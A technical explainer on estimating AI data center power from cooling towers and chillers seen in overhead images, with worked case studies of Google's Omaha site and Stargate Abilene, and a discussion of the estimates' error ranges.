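# Estimating a data center's power from the cooling equipment visible overhead

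## How a data center sheds heat and what shows from above

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computer servers and their electrical and cooling equipment. Servers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule as about one kilowatt of heat for each kilowatt of electricity. At most large sites, this heat leaves through machines on the roof or beside the building, where satellites and aircraft can see them. Analysts count and measure these machines to estimate how much power the computers inside can use.

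Companies seldom publish power figures for their data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced the research group's public database of large AI sites, described the sites' true capacity as opaque until then. Power limits how many AI chips a site can run, so an estimate in megawatts (MW) can also be used to estimate computing capacity.

### Heat as a limit on power

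The method relies on an energy balance. Heat that the cooling equipment doesn't remove stays in the building and warms the air and coolant until the servers slow down or switch off. Nvidia's DGX H100, a widely used AI server, is rated to operate between 5 and 30 °C. A site can therefore exceed its cooling capacity only briefly, so the equipment outside limits the power that the servers can draw continuously.

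A count of the cooling machines gives a data center's *installed capacity*, the most heat the equipment in place could reject. Actual use may be lower, because a half-empty hall may already have its full set of machines, and a count alone does not show whether they are running. Manufacturers rate capacity for stated conditions, often a hot day, and the same machine can usually reject more heat in cool weather.

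People quote several power figures for any one site. *IT power* is the power used by the servers and network equipment. *Total facility power* is IT power plus everything else the site uses, mainly cooling and electrical losses. Total facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which operators normally report as a yearly average. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry average at 1.52 and notes that large new sites routinely report 1.3 or lower.

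Cooling works hardest on the hottest days, so a yearly average PUE understates the power capacity a site needs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses *peak PUE*, which is total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Where it lacks better evidence, the group assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large clouds) and 1.4 for everyone else. Switching from fans to liquid cooling can raise a site's PUE even while lowering its total electricity use, because operators generally count the fans inside servers as IT power.

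Epoch AI has also calculated the peak power use at each level of a site built around Nvidia's GB200 chips. For every watt that the AI chips use, the servers that contain them use 1.53 W, all the IT equipment uses 1.53 × 1.14 = 1.74 W, and the whole facility uses 1.74 × 1.4 = 2.44 W. About 41% of the site's power therefore reaches the AI chips. The group uses the chips' total power to calculate how many there are, then expresses the site's computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

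### Four paths from chip to air

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) suggests following the heat to understand any cooling system. The heat passes through as many as three loops: one takes it out of the server racks, another carries it through the building, and the last releases it outdoors. Engineers call that last step *heat rejection*. For counting purposes, a *cooling unit* is any separate heat-rejection machine visible from above.

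**Air-cooled hall, air-cooled chillers.** Fans inside the servers blow air across the chips and out into the hall. Large air handlers draw the hot air over coils that contain cold water. In a traditional hall, this water arrives at 7 °C and leaves at 13 °C, and the servers receive air at about 22 °C. Pumps then send the warmed water to a chiller, which is a refrigeration machine. There, a refrigerant with a low boiling point absorbs heat from the water and boils. A compressor squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outdoor air. In the condenser, the vapor releases its heat and turns back into liquid, and an expansion valve lowers the liquid's pressure, which cools it again. An *air-cooled chiller* does all of this in one outdoor box, with many small fans that pull outside air across the condenser coils. The compressor allows the chiller to move heat from cool water into much warmer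 air, but it uses a lot of electricity.

**Indoor chillers, cooling towers.** Other sites keep the chillers in an indoor mechanical room and cool the condensers with water. Pumps send this water to *cooling towers* outside, which spray it over a porous filling while a fan drives air through. Some of the water evaporates, carrying away heat, and the rest returns to the chiller. Evaporation can cool the water below the outdoor air temperature, which reduces the compressor's work. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put large water-cooled chillers at about seven units of cooling per unit of electricity, compared with four for an air-cooled model on a 35 °C day. A single indoor chiller can handle 15 or even 20 MW but is hidden from overhead. The towers are visible, and they release all the heat that the chillers remove from the hall, plus the heat from the compressors.

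**Direct liquid cooling with chillers.** AI hardware is packed too densely for air to cool it well. An ordinary rack uses about 10 kW, while a rack of 72 GB200-generation chips uses about 120 kW. NVIDIA writes that air would have to be below freezing, or move at near-gale speed, to cool racks like these. *Direct liquid cooling* runs liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The liquid then flows to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to the building's water loop.

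From that point on, the heat can follow the same path as in an air-cooled hall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* lists two common endings: an indoor chiller with a cooling tower, or an air-cooled chiller. A site can therefore switch its chips to liquid cooling and look much the same from above. It also keeps some air cooling, since the cold plates cover only the hottest parts. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) puts the share of heat that still goes to air at about 20% or more. Johnson Controls, a maker of cooling equipment, has published a design for very large AI sites in which air-cooled chillers serve the liquid-cooled and air-cooled loads through separate loops, without cooling towers.

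In direct liquid cooling, plates fixed to the chips work well even with fairly warm liquid, which may need no refrigeration. A *dry cooler* is a fan-blown radiator that cools liquid with outside air, without a compressor or evaporation. In practice, it can cool the liquid only to within a few degrees of the air temperature. In Masanet's example, the chips receive liquid at 45 °C and the dry cooler can bring it within 5 °C of the air temperature, so it suffices until the outdoor air reaches 40 °C, which few places exceed for long. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates that air-cooled servers need a building loop at around 29 °C. A dry cooler cannot supply that on a summer afternoon, so sites may mix their equipment. The same paper mentions a large data center that uses dry coolers for its liquid-cooled AI servers and adds evaporative cooling for the rest.

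Companies often describe such systems as *closed loop*, which means that a circuit reuses the same liquid instead of evaporating it. The term causes confusion because, as Masanet points out, the loop that carries heat through the building is always closed, even at a site whose towers evaporate large amounts of water outside. Some towers also keep the coolant in a closed circuit but consume water by spraying it over the pipes. A closed-loop system still has to release its heat, and a site that gives up evaporation usually needs more equipment outdoors to do so.

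Some data centers pass their heat to a river or the sea instead of the outdoor air, or sell it to heat nearby buildings. Others blow outside air straight through the halls and have no chillers, towers or dry coolers. An analyst can count little or no cooling equipment at such sites. Epoch AI considers cooling without a clear outdoor footprint rare among modern AI data centers, because their heat is so concentrated.

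### The sums for a 100 MW hall

Suppose that a hall has 100 MW of IT power. Masanet offers two rules of thumb for sizing its chillers: add 10% for electrical losses inside the hall, which also end up as heat, and multiply by a safety factor of 1.2. The hall then needs

100 MW × 1.1 × 1.2 = 132 MW of cooling.

This is about 37,500 tons of refrigeration, the cooling industry's standard unit (one ton is about 3.5 kW). Masanet reports a total of about 34,000 tons, which matches the sum without the losses.

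The ratio of cooling capacity to IT power is the *cooling overhead*, 1.32 in this case. An analyst with an image can estimate the cooling capacity and divide by this ratio to get IT power. If the cooling equipment outside can reject 132 MW of heat, the IT power is 100 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 140 MW for the whole facility. With a hyperscaler's PUE of 1.2, the total would be 120 MW.

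The overhead isn't visible in a photograph, and engineers differ in how much spare capacity they install. Epoch AI reasons that cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power. That holds in the example if the peak PUE is 1.4 but fails if it is 1.2, because the 132 MW of cooling, which includes spare machines, then exceeds the 120 MW the entire site can draw. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) simulates a 10 kW load with heat-rejection units rated at about 25 kW, and calls such oversizing consistent with normal practice, in which designers allow for breakdowns and the hottest weather. A 10 kW model is poor evidence for the margin at a 100 MW site, where one spare unit is a much smaller fraction of the total. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed overhead. If it were 2.5, the same 132 MW of equipment would serve only 53 MW of servers.

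The number of machines varies even more with the type of cooling. The table uses the sizes that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give for large units. The load for the towers is the 132 MW plus about one seventh, because they also remove the heat from the indoor chillers' compressors.

| Unit outdoors | Fans on each | Capacity of a large unit | Units for the 100 MW hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower cell | Usually one, large | 7–8 MW | About 20 |
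| Air-cooled chiller | 18, small | 2 MW | 66 |
| Dry cooler | More than 20, small | 2 MW | 66 |

The same hall could thus have about twenty fans visible from above, or well over a thousand, depending on the kind of cooling machine it uses. An analyst needs to know which kind it is to estimate power from a fan count.

### Telling the machines apart

Fans are useful to count because air carries the heat away. The heat an air-cooled condenser rejects each second equals the mass of air that flows through it in that second, times the specific heat of air, times the air's temperature rise. If the temperature rise is similar across machines, twice as many fans of the same size and speed remove twice as much heat. Barth, Menberg and colleagues checked this relation against the specifications of 527 chiller models in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* and adopted the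 number of fans as their measure of capacity. For cooling towers, they used the area the tower covers instead, because evaporation from the wet filling removes much of the heat.

Cooling towers appear as square or rectangular blocks, often joined in a row, with a few large round openings on top. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention looks for them because badly maintained towers can spread Legionnaires' disease. Its *Strategies for Identifying Cooling Towers* advises investigators to look for fans that are larger and slower than those of air conditioners, with wider gaps between the blades. In an aerial photograph, a running air conditioner's fan blades blur, but a tower's do not. Water pipes between the unit and the building are another clue.

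Some towers have their fans at the bottom or on the side, where overhead images don't show them. Barth and colleagues cite a market share of up to 40% for this type. They identified these towers by a metal grid on top and either piping or a fan housing at the side. Their detection software did somewhat worse on them than on towers with a visible fan (an average precision of 0.80 versus 0.87).

Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with a grid of small fans on the roof. They stand in rows on top of the building or along its walls, and in a coarser image the fans may appear only as dark holes. Dry coolers are long radiators topped with the same kind of small fans. The two can be hard to distinguish from directly overhead because a chiller's compressor sits beneath its fans. Confusing them may have little effect on an estimate of IT power, since the largest units of both kinds handle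 about 2 MW of heat. It has a larger effect on an estimate of total facility power, because the 2 MW chiller in the table needs about 500 kW of electricity on a 35 °C day, while a dry cooler has no compressor to power.

Backup generators also stand in long rows beside a data hall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as thin rectangles without fans, evenly spaced along the building. Exhaust stacks sometimes stick up from them. The electrical substation is usually an open grey lot full of metal frames and transformers in the United States, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building. Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling units, generators and a substation.

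How much of this an analyst can make out depends on how much ground each pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists sets 50 cm as the minimum for identifying the main features of a site, and says that a chiller's small fans generally become distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm. At 50 cm per pixel, a tower fan five meters wide spans ten pixels, while a chiller fan one meter wide spans two and may merge with its neighbors. At 30 cm, the chiller fan spans a little over three pixels. Barth and colleagues trained their software on images with pixels of 7 to 30 cm, most of them fine enough to make small fans easy to count. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to tell when land was cleared or a roof was completed, but not to see a chiller. A recent commercial image that is sharp enough costs hundreds to several thousand dollars.

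## Google Omaha: converting cooling towers into megawatts and checking against a permit

Google cools its AI data centers in northwest Omaha, Nebraska, with evaporative cooling towers. The site was still under construction when *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha* (Gonzalez, 2023) reported that the company wanted to expand there. State regulators have since published how much water the towers circulate, so an analyst can estimate the towers' capacity from an image and check it against a figure from the owner's permit.

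### The cooling model

Epoch AI built its cooling model by fitting regressions to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The regressions estimate a machine's typical capacity from its visible features: the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area of the whole unit. For air-cooled chillers, the model predicts capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model because evaporation allows a tower to reject much more heat per fan.

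Two formulas turn the capacity of one unit into the power of a site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A 10% error in the capacity per unit causes a 10% error in both results, while an error in the peak PUE affects only the second.

The default peak PUEs, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, are judgments based on published averages. Epoch AI cites an industry average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, and an average of 1.09 across Google's data centers in 2025. It expects a site's peak PUE to be slightly higher than its average, although its 1.4 default is slightly below the industry average.

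The group also cites *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (2023), an earlier study of cooling equipment in cities published in *Applied Energy*. Barth, Schüppler, Menberg and Blum trained software to find chillers and towers in aerial photographs, then estimated capacity from the number of fans on each air-cooled condenser and the diameter of each tower's fans. In Brühl, an industrial area in Freiburg, Germany, they estimated 205 MW of cooling capacity. The software found 88% of it, and 88% of its detections were correct. In the city center, which had 18.6 MW, it found 87% of the capacity, but only 77% of its detections were correct.

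Barth and colleagues published the formulas for their later study of Manhattan. The formulas give a capacity of 53.3 kW per fan for an air-cooled chiller and 130.5 kW per square meter of floor area for a tower with its fan on top. By the first formula, a chiller with 18 fans would provide about 960 kW of cooling, but the large data center chillers described earlier have 18 fans and provide about 2 MW. A regression that works for the mixed equipment on city roofs can therefore be badly wrong for the machines at an AI site, even if the fan count is exact.

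### Seven towers or fourteen

Epoch AI illustrates its tower model with a close-up of one Google building in Omaha. According to the caption, the building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter, and their modeled capacity totals 210.5 MW. The caption compares this with a permit document listing a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute (gpm).

The same flow appears in the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), which accompanied a draft air-quality permit. The permit holder is Westwood Solutions LLC, and Google's name does not appear. Air regulators ask about cooling towers because a little of the water escapes as droplets, and the minerals dissolved in it become airborne dust. To find the most dust the towers could release in a year, the department assumed that they ran at maximum flow every hour, and calculated about five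 tons.

Engineers rate cooling towers in tower tons, and by convention each ton corresponds to a flow of 3 gpm and 4,396 watts of heat. The conversion to megawatts is

144,480 gpm ÷ 3 = 48,160 tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 212 MW.

The model's 210.5 MW is within 1% of this. However, the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy lists that flow for 14 towers, seven at each of two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gpm. One building's flow is therefore 72,240 gpm, which converts to 106 MW. If the model gave 210.5 MW for seven towers, it was too high by a factor of two and matched the permit only because the comparison used the flow for both buildings.

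| | 210.5 MW from 7 towers | 210.5 MW from 14 towers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's capacity per fan | 15.0 MW | 7.5 MW |
| Permitted flow for these towers | 72,240 gpm | 144,480 gpm |
| Capacity converted from flow | 106 MW | 212 MW |
| Model's capacity ÷ estimated IT power | 2.7 | 1.33 |

The caption probably describes one building but gives the capacity of two. A capacity of 7.5 MW per fan agrees with the 7–8 MW that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give for a large tower cell, whereas 15 MW would be about double. The IT power in the last row comes from Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, which lists 79 MW for each building. The 210.5 MW figure is 1.33 times the 158 MW of two buildings, which is a plausible cooling overhead, but 2.7 times the 79 MW of one building, which would mean that Google had installed far more cooling than the servers need.

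The backup generators also suggest that there are 14 towers. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy lists 81 diesel engines at the two buildings, which at full load would burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW. Large diesel generators turn roughly 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so these could supply about 235 MW. That is enough for a combined 158 MW of IT power and the cooling it needs, with some engines left as spares. If each building had 210.5 MW of cooling and the same overhead of 1.33, the two would have 316 MW of IT power, far more than the generators could support. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from tower sizes, since some large AI sites have much less backup power than their peak demand.

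The model's result is within 1% of the permit figure if 14 towers is the right number, but the measurements aren't precise enough to guarantee such a close match. If a tower's capacity is proportional to the area of its fan openings, measuring a 5.5-meter fan one pixel too wide would raise the estimate by 11% in an image with 30 cm pixels and by 19% in one with 50 cm pixels. The close match is therefore partly due to luck, or to adjustments the group made after seeing the permit.

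### What a tower ton assumes

A ton of refrigeration, the unit used for chillers, is 12,000 British thermal units (BTU) per hour, or about 3.5 kW, while a tower ton is 15,000 BTU per hour, or about 4.4 kW. *Cooling Towers*, a chapter in the handbook of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, attributes the difference to heat from the chiller's compressor. Engineers assumed that the compressor added 3,000 BTU for every 12,000 BTU the chiller removed from a building.

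ASHRAE defines the tower ton as cooling 3 gpm of water from 95 °F to 85 °F (35 °C to 29 °C) when the air's wet-bulb temperature is 78 °F (26 °C). The wet-bulb temperature is the lowest that water can reach by evaporating into the air, and it is lower in dry air than in humid air at the same temperature. The amount of heat follows from the flow and the temperature drop:

heat in BTU per hour = 500 × flow in gpm × temperature drop in °F.

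The factor of 500 is the weight of a gallon of water, about 8.34 pounds, times the 60 minutes in an hour. At 3 gpm and a 10 °F drop, the formula gives 500 × 3 × 10 = 15,000 BTU per hour.

The department's fact sheet for the Omaha permit gives the water flow but no temperatures, so the conversion assumes that the water cools by 10 °F. At 144,480 gpm, each degree Fahrenheit of cooling corresponds to 21.2 MW of heat. The towers reject 169 MW if the water cools by 8 °F and 254 MW if it cools by 12 °F.

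ASHRAE points out that the temperature drop across a cooling tower depends on the heat load and the flow, while the tower's size determines how close the water gets to the wet-bulb temperature. A larger tower therefore does not necessarily produce a larger drop. If the servers produce more heat and the flow stays the same, the water returns to the tower hotter, and the tower rejects the extra heat. But the water it sends back is also warmer, and if the heat keeps increasing, that water becomes too warm for the chillers or servers. A tower's rated capacity is thus the heat it can reject while delivering water at a specified temperature in specified weather.

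Both Omaha figures are estimates. The model's 210.5 MW is based on the specifications of similar towers, and the permit's 212 MW is based on the maximum flow and a standard temperature drop. Neither uses heat measured at the site. Their agreement is good evidence that an analyst can judge a tower's size from its fans, but it doesn't show how much electricity the servers use or could use.

The conventional figure for compressor heat, 3,000 BTU per hour per ton of refrigeration, is also out of date. Airreps' *Heat Balance* (2022), an equipment supplier's white paper, calculates that it corresponds to a compressor using 0.879 kW per ton. That may have been typical in the mid-20th century. A more typical modern figure is 0.560 kW, which adds only 1,911 BTU per hour, so the tower rejects 13,911 BTU per hour for each ton. If Omaha's engineers allowed 3 gpm per ton and installed chillers of this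 efficiency, the water would cool by about 9.3 °F at full load and the towers would reject 196 MW, 7% less than the permit conversion gives.

Researchers convert water flow to cooling capacity in different ways. To estimate how much water Manhattan's towers consume, Barth and colleagues assumed a flow of 3 gpm for every 3.51 kW of cooling capacity, which is one ton of refrigeration without the compressor heat. By their convention, the flow at Omaha corresponds to 169 MW. The estimate of 212 MW for the same towers is about a quarter higher because it uses a different conversion, and an analyst might mistake that difference for an error.

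### From cooling capacity to IT power

The permit can be used to check the towers' capacity, but not the next step, dividing by the cooling overhead. The implied overhead at Omaha is 210.5 ÷ 158 = 1.33. If the site's chillers are as efficient as those in the Airreps example, compressor heat accounts for a factor of 1.16, which leaves about 1.15 for electrical losses and spare capacity. One spare tower among the seven at each building would alone require a factor of 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17. So either Google keeps less than one full tower in reserve for each building, or the IT power is lower than 79 MW, or the chillers add less heat than assumed here.

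Masanet's rules of thumb, applied earlier to a 100 MW hall, give a lower estimate of IT power. Under them, each megawatt of IT power needs 1.32 MW of chiller capacity, or about 1.51 MW at the towers once compressor heat is included. Dividing 210.5 MW by 1.51 gives 140 MW of IT power for the two buildings instead of 158 MW. The choice of overhead changes the answer by 12%, far more than the difference between the model and the permit.

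At the hyperscaler default PUE of 1.2, the two buildings would have a total facility power of 158 × 1.2 = 190 MW. The towers' capacity is about 11% higher, much as the cooling for the 100 MW hall exceeded that hall's total facility power at the same PUE. Either at least 20 MW of the towers' rated capacity is spare, or the buildings can draw more than 190 MW.

In an overview of its database, Epoch AI says the actual power use of AI data centers averages 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For the two Omaha buildings, that would be 114–152 MW of the 190 MW.

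The same amount of power can also support very different amounts of computing, and this difference isn't visible in an overhead image of the cooling towers. According to Epoch AI, a third Omaha building began operating around the end of June 2026. Epoch assigns it 79 MW of IT power, the same as each of the others, but estimates computing capacity at 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first building, 48,000 for the second and 111,000 for the third, because it assumes that Google fills newer buildings with newer, more efficient chips.

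Permits can also reveal cooling equipment before it is built. In July 2026, the state proposed to allow another 24 towers with two cells each, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*. The notice doesn't give their flow or say which buildings they would serve. If they have the same capacity as the first 14, they would add about 360 MW of cooling, enough for about 270 MW of IT power at an overhead of 1.33. Epoch AI has so far projected two more buildings totaling 158 MW.

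### How accurate the estimates are

Specifications suggest that a machine's true capacity could be between half and twice the estimate from Epoch AI's cooling model, depending on how the operator runs it. TechSpot attributes this range to fan speed, though water temperature and weather also matter. Epoch AI has not seen errors this large in practice, and its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained a true cooling capacity. Omaha appears to be one of them, although the "true" capacity there depends on the assumed 10 °F.

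For other sites, the group compared the model with reference values, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips. The model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of these values. Part of the disagreement may come from the reference values. A chip count is usually more reliable than a cooling count, but converting it to IT power also requires assumptions, including the 14% the group adds for IT equipment outside the AI servers.

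In its broadest figure, the group expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the two Omaha buildings, this means a range of 113–221 MW around the estimate of 158 MW. One estimate in five would be off by more than that factor, which matters if the count is used to show whether a site has broken an agreed limit.

| Error figure | Range for an estimate of 158 MW |
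|---|---|
| Reference comparisons (77% to 118%) | 134–205 MW |
| Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | 113–221 MW |
| Specifications, a factor of 2 either way | 79–316 MW |

The narrowest of these ranges is also the least informative about new sites, because Epoch AI tuned its model using the same reference data the model was compared with. The group says in a note to its methodology that the largest error was higher before this tuning, which also drew on theoretical considerations. A model usually does worse on sites that played no part in its tuning. Consistent with this, every reference comparison fell within a factor of about 1.3, but Epoch AI expects only 80% of its estimates to fall within 1.4.

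Tuning can also hide errors that cancel out. The formula divides capacity by overhead, so a capacity that is 20% too high and an overhead that is 20% too high give the correct IT power. The result would look right at sites resembling the reference sites but would be wrong at a site with an unfamiliar type of chiller, or with more spare machines, where only one of the two errors applied.

It makes sense to tune the model to sites whose true figures are known outside the company, because there are so few of them and physical considerations limit how far the group can reasonably adjust the model. But a convincing test would require the group to stop adjusting the model, publish estimates for new sites, and only then look at those sites' permits or chip counts. The error figures also assume that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly, which the group at first failed to do at Microsoft's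 Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

Barth and colleagues ran a test closer to this. They fitted their tower regression to manufacturers' data, then applied it to 596 towers in Manhattan whose capacities appear in a New York State registry. The estimated total was 23% too high, and the average deviation was 48%. The regression generally overestimated towers above 16 MW. The errors were smaller for 36 air-cooled chillers at a research campus in Germany, where the total was 7.7% too high and the average deviation was 18.5%. These results show how much accuracy a regression fitted to catalogue data can lose on real buildings, though they don't transfer directly to Epoch AI's model, which uses different inputs and deals with larger sites. Barth and colleagues then used the deviations to correct their regressions, so their final estimates for Manhattan have the same tuning problem.

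Adding up estimates for many sites cancels some errors but not others. Barth and colleagues put the uncertainty in cooling capacity at 51% for a single building but about 2% for all of Manhattan, because they treated the errors of individual machines as independent, so high and low estimates largely cancelled. Misread fan diameters might cancel in the same way across a country's data centers. But if analysts used the same cooling overhead everywhere, a value 10% too high would make every estimate about 9% too low, and the total would be too low by the same percentage however many sites were included.

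## Stargate Abilene: liquid-cooled chips with rows of chillers outside

Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is the first site of a $500 billion data center project by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the eight buildings at 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Liquid carries heat away from the chips and, unlike at Google's Omaha site, no water evaporates, but long rows of fans still stand along both sides of every building.

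### From the cold plate to the chiller

According to Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024*, Abilene combines cold plates on the chips with air-cooled chillers. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) describes the water loop that carries heat to the chillers as fully closed and says that rejecting the heat consumes no water.

The outdoor part of the path is thus the same as for an air-cooled hall. *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers* (Grizzel, 2026) compares the system to a car's, where the coolant stays in the pipes but the car still needs a radiator and a fan. Some newer designs, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, can use cooling water warm enough that they don't need chillers.

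The chillers also use a lot of power. Each Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power, and Masanet's 10% allowance for electrical losses brings the heat to 113 MW. At four units of cooling per unit of electricity, the efficiency that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give for a 35 °C day, the chillers need 28 MW. The building's total is then

103 + 10 + 28 = 141 MW,

or 1.37 times the IT power, before pumps and lighting. This supports Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 for sites that hyperscalers don't run.

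In winter, cold outdoor air can do much of the cooling while the compressors run less, so the yearly average is lower. Crusoe designs its data centers for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3. *Crusoe's 2025 Impact Report* (Chan, 2026) gives a wider range of 1.2 to 1.4 for Abilene's first two buildings.

### Counting one building's chillers

In a close-up image of the site, Epoch AI found a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each and judged them to be air-cooled chillers. CitriniResearch's *Stargate*, an investment newsletter based on drone footage, counts 39 units on each side of a building. That makes 78 units and 1,872 fans per building, and 624 units across the site.

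The newsletter calls the units cooling towers in one place and dry coolers in another. *Vulcan Weekly Research*, in which the energy data company SynMax describes its own drone survey, also calls them dry coolers, a few lines after quoting Crusoe's statement that they are air-cooled chillers. Crusoe, the builder, knows what it bought, so the labels are wrong, but the count of units is still useful. An analyst who took "cooling tower" literally and applied a large tower cell's 7–8 MW to each unit would get more than 500 MW of cooling for one building.

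An analyst could also overcount by mistaking other equipment for chillers. CitriniResearch noticed further rows containing 768 units across the site, and thought they were probably air handlers or transformers. Including them would raise the count for each building from 78 to 174.

Multiplying the count by the capacity of one chiller gives the total cooling capacity. The table shows the results for three possible capacities, each divided by 1.32, the cooling overhead from the earlier 100 MW example.

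| Basis for the capacity | Capacity per chiller | 78 chillers | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan regression, 53.3 kW per fan | 1.28 MW | 100 MW | 76 MW |
| Average at xAI's Colossus 2 | 1.68 MW | 131 MW | 99 MW |
| Catalogue chiller, 2 MW from 18 fans | 2.67 MW | 208 MW | 158 MW |

The middle value comes from SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, which equates 119 air-cooled chillers with roughly 200 MW of cooling. The result is within 4% of Abilene's 103 MW, but this is partly luck, because the chillers at the two sites may differ in size. The catalogue value is high because a chiller can remove less heat when it has to make colder water or work in hotter air than its rating assumes. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the 2 MW rating applies when the water enters at 20 °C and returns at 30 °C. Working backward from 103 MW with the same overhead gives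 about 1.74 MW of cooling per Abilene chiller, or 73 kW per fan.

Even with a perfect count, the estimate of IT power can vary by a factor of two, but that is still precise enough to help determine whether each building holds up to 50,000 chips or 100,000. Crusoe has said that each building can hold up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", which is ambiguous because an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips. Read literally, that means 50,000 racks and about 6,000 MW per building. Epoch AI finds that companies using such phrases usually mean individual chips. However, CitriniResearch quotes a company statement that gives a figure of up to 100,000 chips per building. At Nvidia's maximum of 1.2 kW per chip, and 1.74 W of IT power for each watt of chip power, 100,000 chips would need 209 MW of IT power. Each of the 78 chillers would then have to remove 2.9 MW of heat, which is more than even the catalogue value allows,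 so the chiller count supports the figure of 50,000.

### Six estimates of the same building

Epoch AI compared six values for total facility power per building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. Some are direct reports of power capacity, while others come from Epoch's cooling and chip models. Epoch also lists the site's substations and gas turbines as evidence. The methodology does not list the six values, but most of the range can be reproduced from published figures.

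| Evidence | Starting figure | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller count | 78 chillers at 1.68 MW | 139 MW |
| Company reports of IT power | 206 MW for two buildings | 144 MW |
| Chip count | 50,000 chips at 1.2 kW | 146 MW |
| Planned site capacity | 1,200 MW for eight buildings | 150 MW |
| Substations | 200 MW + 1,000 MW for eight buildings | 150 MW |
| Gas turbines | 360 MW for two buildings | 180 MW |

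The estimates in the first three rows are IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.4, so an error in that factor would shift all three. At a PUE of 1.2, the 103 MW in the company reports would become 124 MW of facility power instead of 144 MW. Epoch AI's choice of 147 MW implies a factor of 1.43. Epoch AI's current data fields list 288 MW for the first two buildings, or 144 MW each.

The other rows give the capacity of the power supply, which may include reserves. The turbine figure is the highest, and it assumes that the plant serves only the first two buildings, the ones its air permit application covers. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* confirms the 360 MW from permit documents. Crusoe intends to use the turbines eventually for backup, and a backup plant normally has spare capacity in case a turbine fails. With one of its larger, 38 MW turbines out of service, the plant could supply 161 MW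 per building.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that reports on the Stargate sites sometimes give IT power and sometimes total facility power. SynMax cites an industry database that lists 120 MW for each Abilene building, without saying which kind of power this is. The number would be below the figures from all six of Epoch AI's sources if it is facility power, and would imply 168 MW of facility power if it is IT power.

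Several of these sources are not independent. The company reports, the planned capacity and the chip count all come from the site's developer and its customers, and engineers presumably sized the substations for the same design. Their agreement shows that the companies have been consistent, but the sources would also agree if they all repeated one wrong number. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six buildings represented 618 MW, which is exactly 6 × 103 MW. This confirms that 103 MW per building is still the companies' official figure, but it adds little evidence that the figure is correct.

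The chiller count is more independent of the companies than the capacity per chiller, because outsiders counted the chillers in their own images. If Abilene was among the sites Epoch AI used to tune its cooling model, the model's estimate partly reflects the companies' own figures.

Multiplying one building's estimate by eight is unreliable because the buildings may differ. Epoch AI noticed that the later ones have slightly larger chillers and took this as a sign of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which use somewhat more power. Yet both Epoch AI and Oracle assign 103 MW to each building. Either the extra cooling is a larger safety margin, or the figure for the later buildings is a little too low.

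### Spare chillers

Data centers install more cooling machines than they need so that one can fail or be serviced without shutting down servers. N is the number of machines needed to carry the full load. N+1 means one spare, N+2 means two, and 2N means a complete second set. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that data halls built for maintenance without downtime typically have N+1 or N+2 air handlers, with 2N for the pipes that connect them.

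The effect of spares on a count depends on how the designers group the chillers, since each group may have its own spare. The table shows some possible arrangements for 78 chillers of 1.68 MW each. The last column gives the error if an analyst assumes there are no spares.

| Arrangement | Spare chillers | Spare cooling | Overestimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 for the building | 1 | 1.7 MW | 1% |
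| N+1 for each side | 2 | 3.4 MW | 3% |
| N+2 for each side | 4 | 6.7 MW | 5% |
| N+1 for each group of 13 | 6 | 10 MW | 8% |
| 2N | 39 | 66 MW | 100% |

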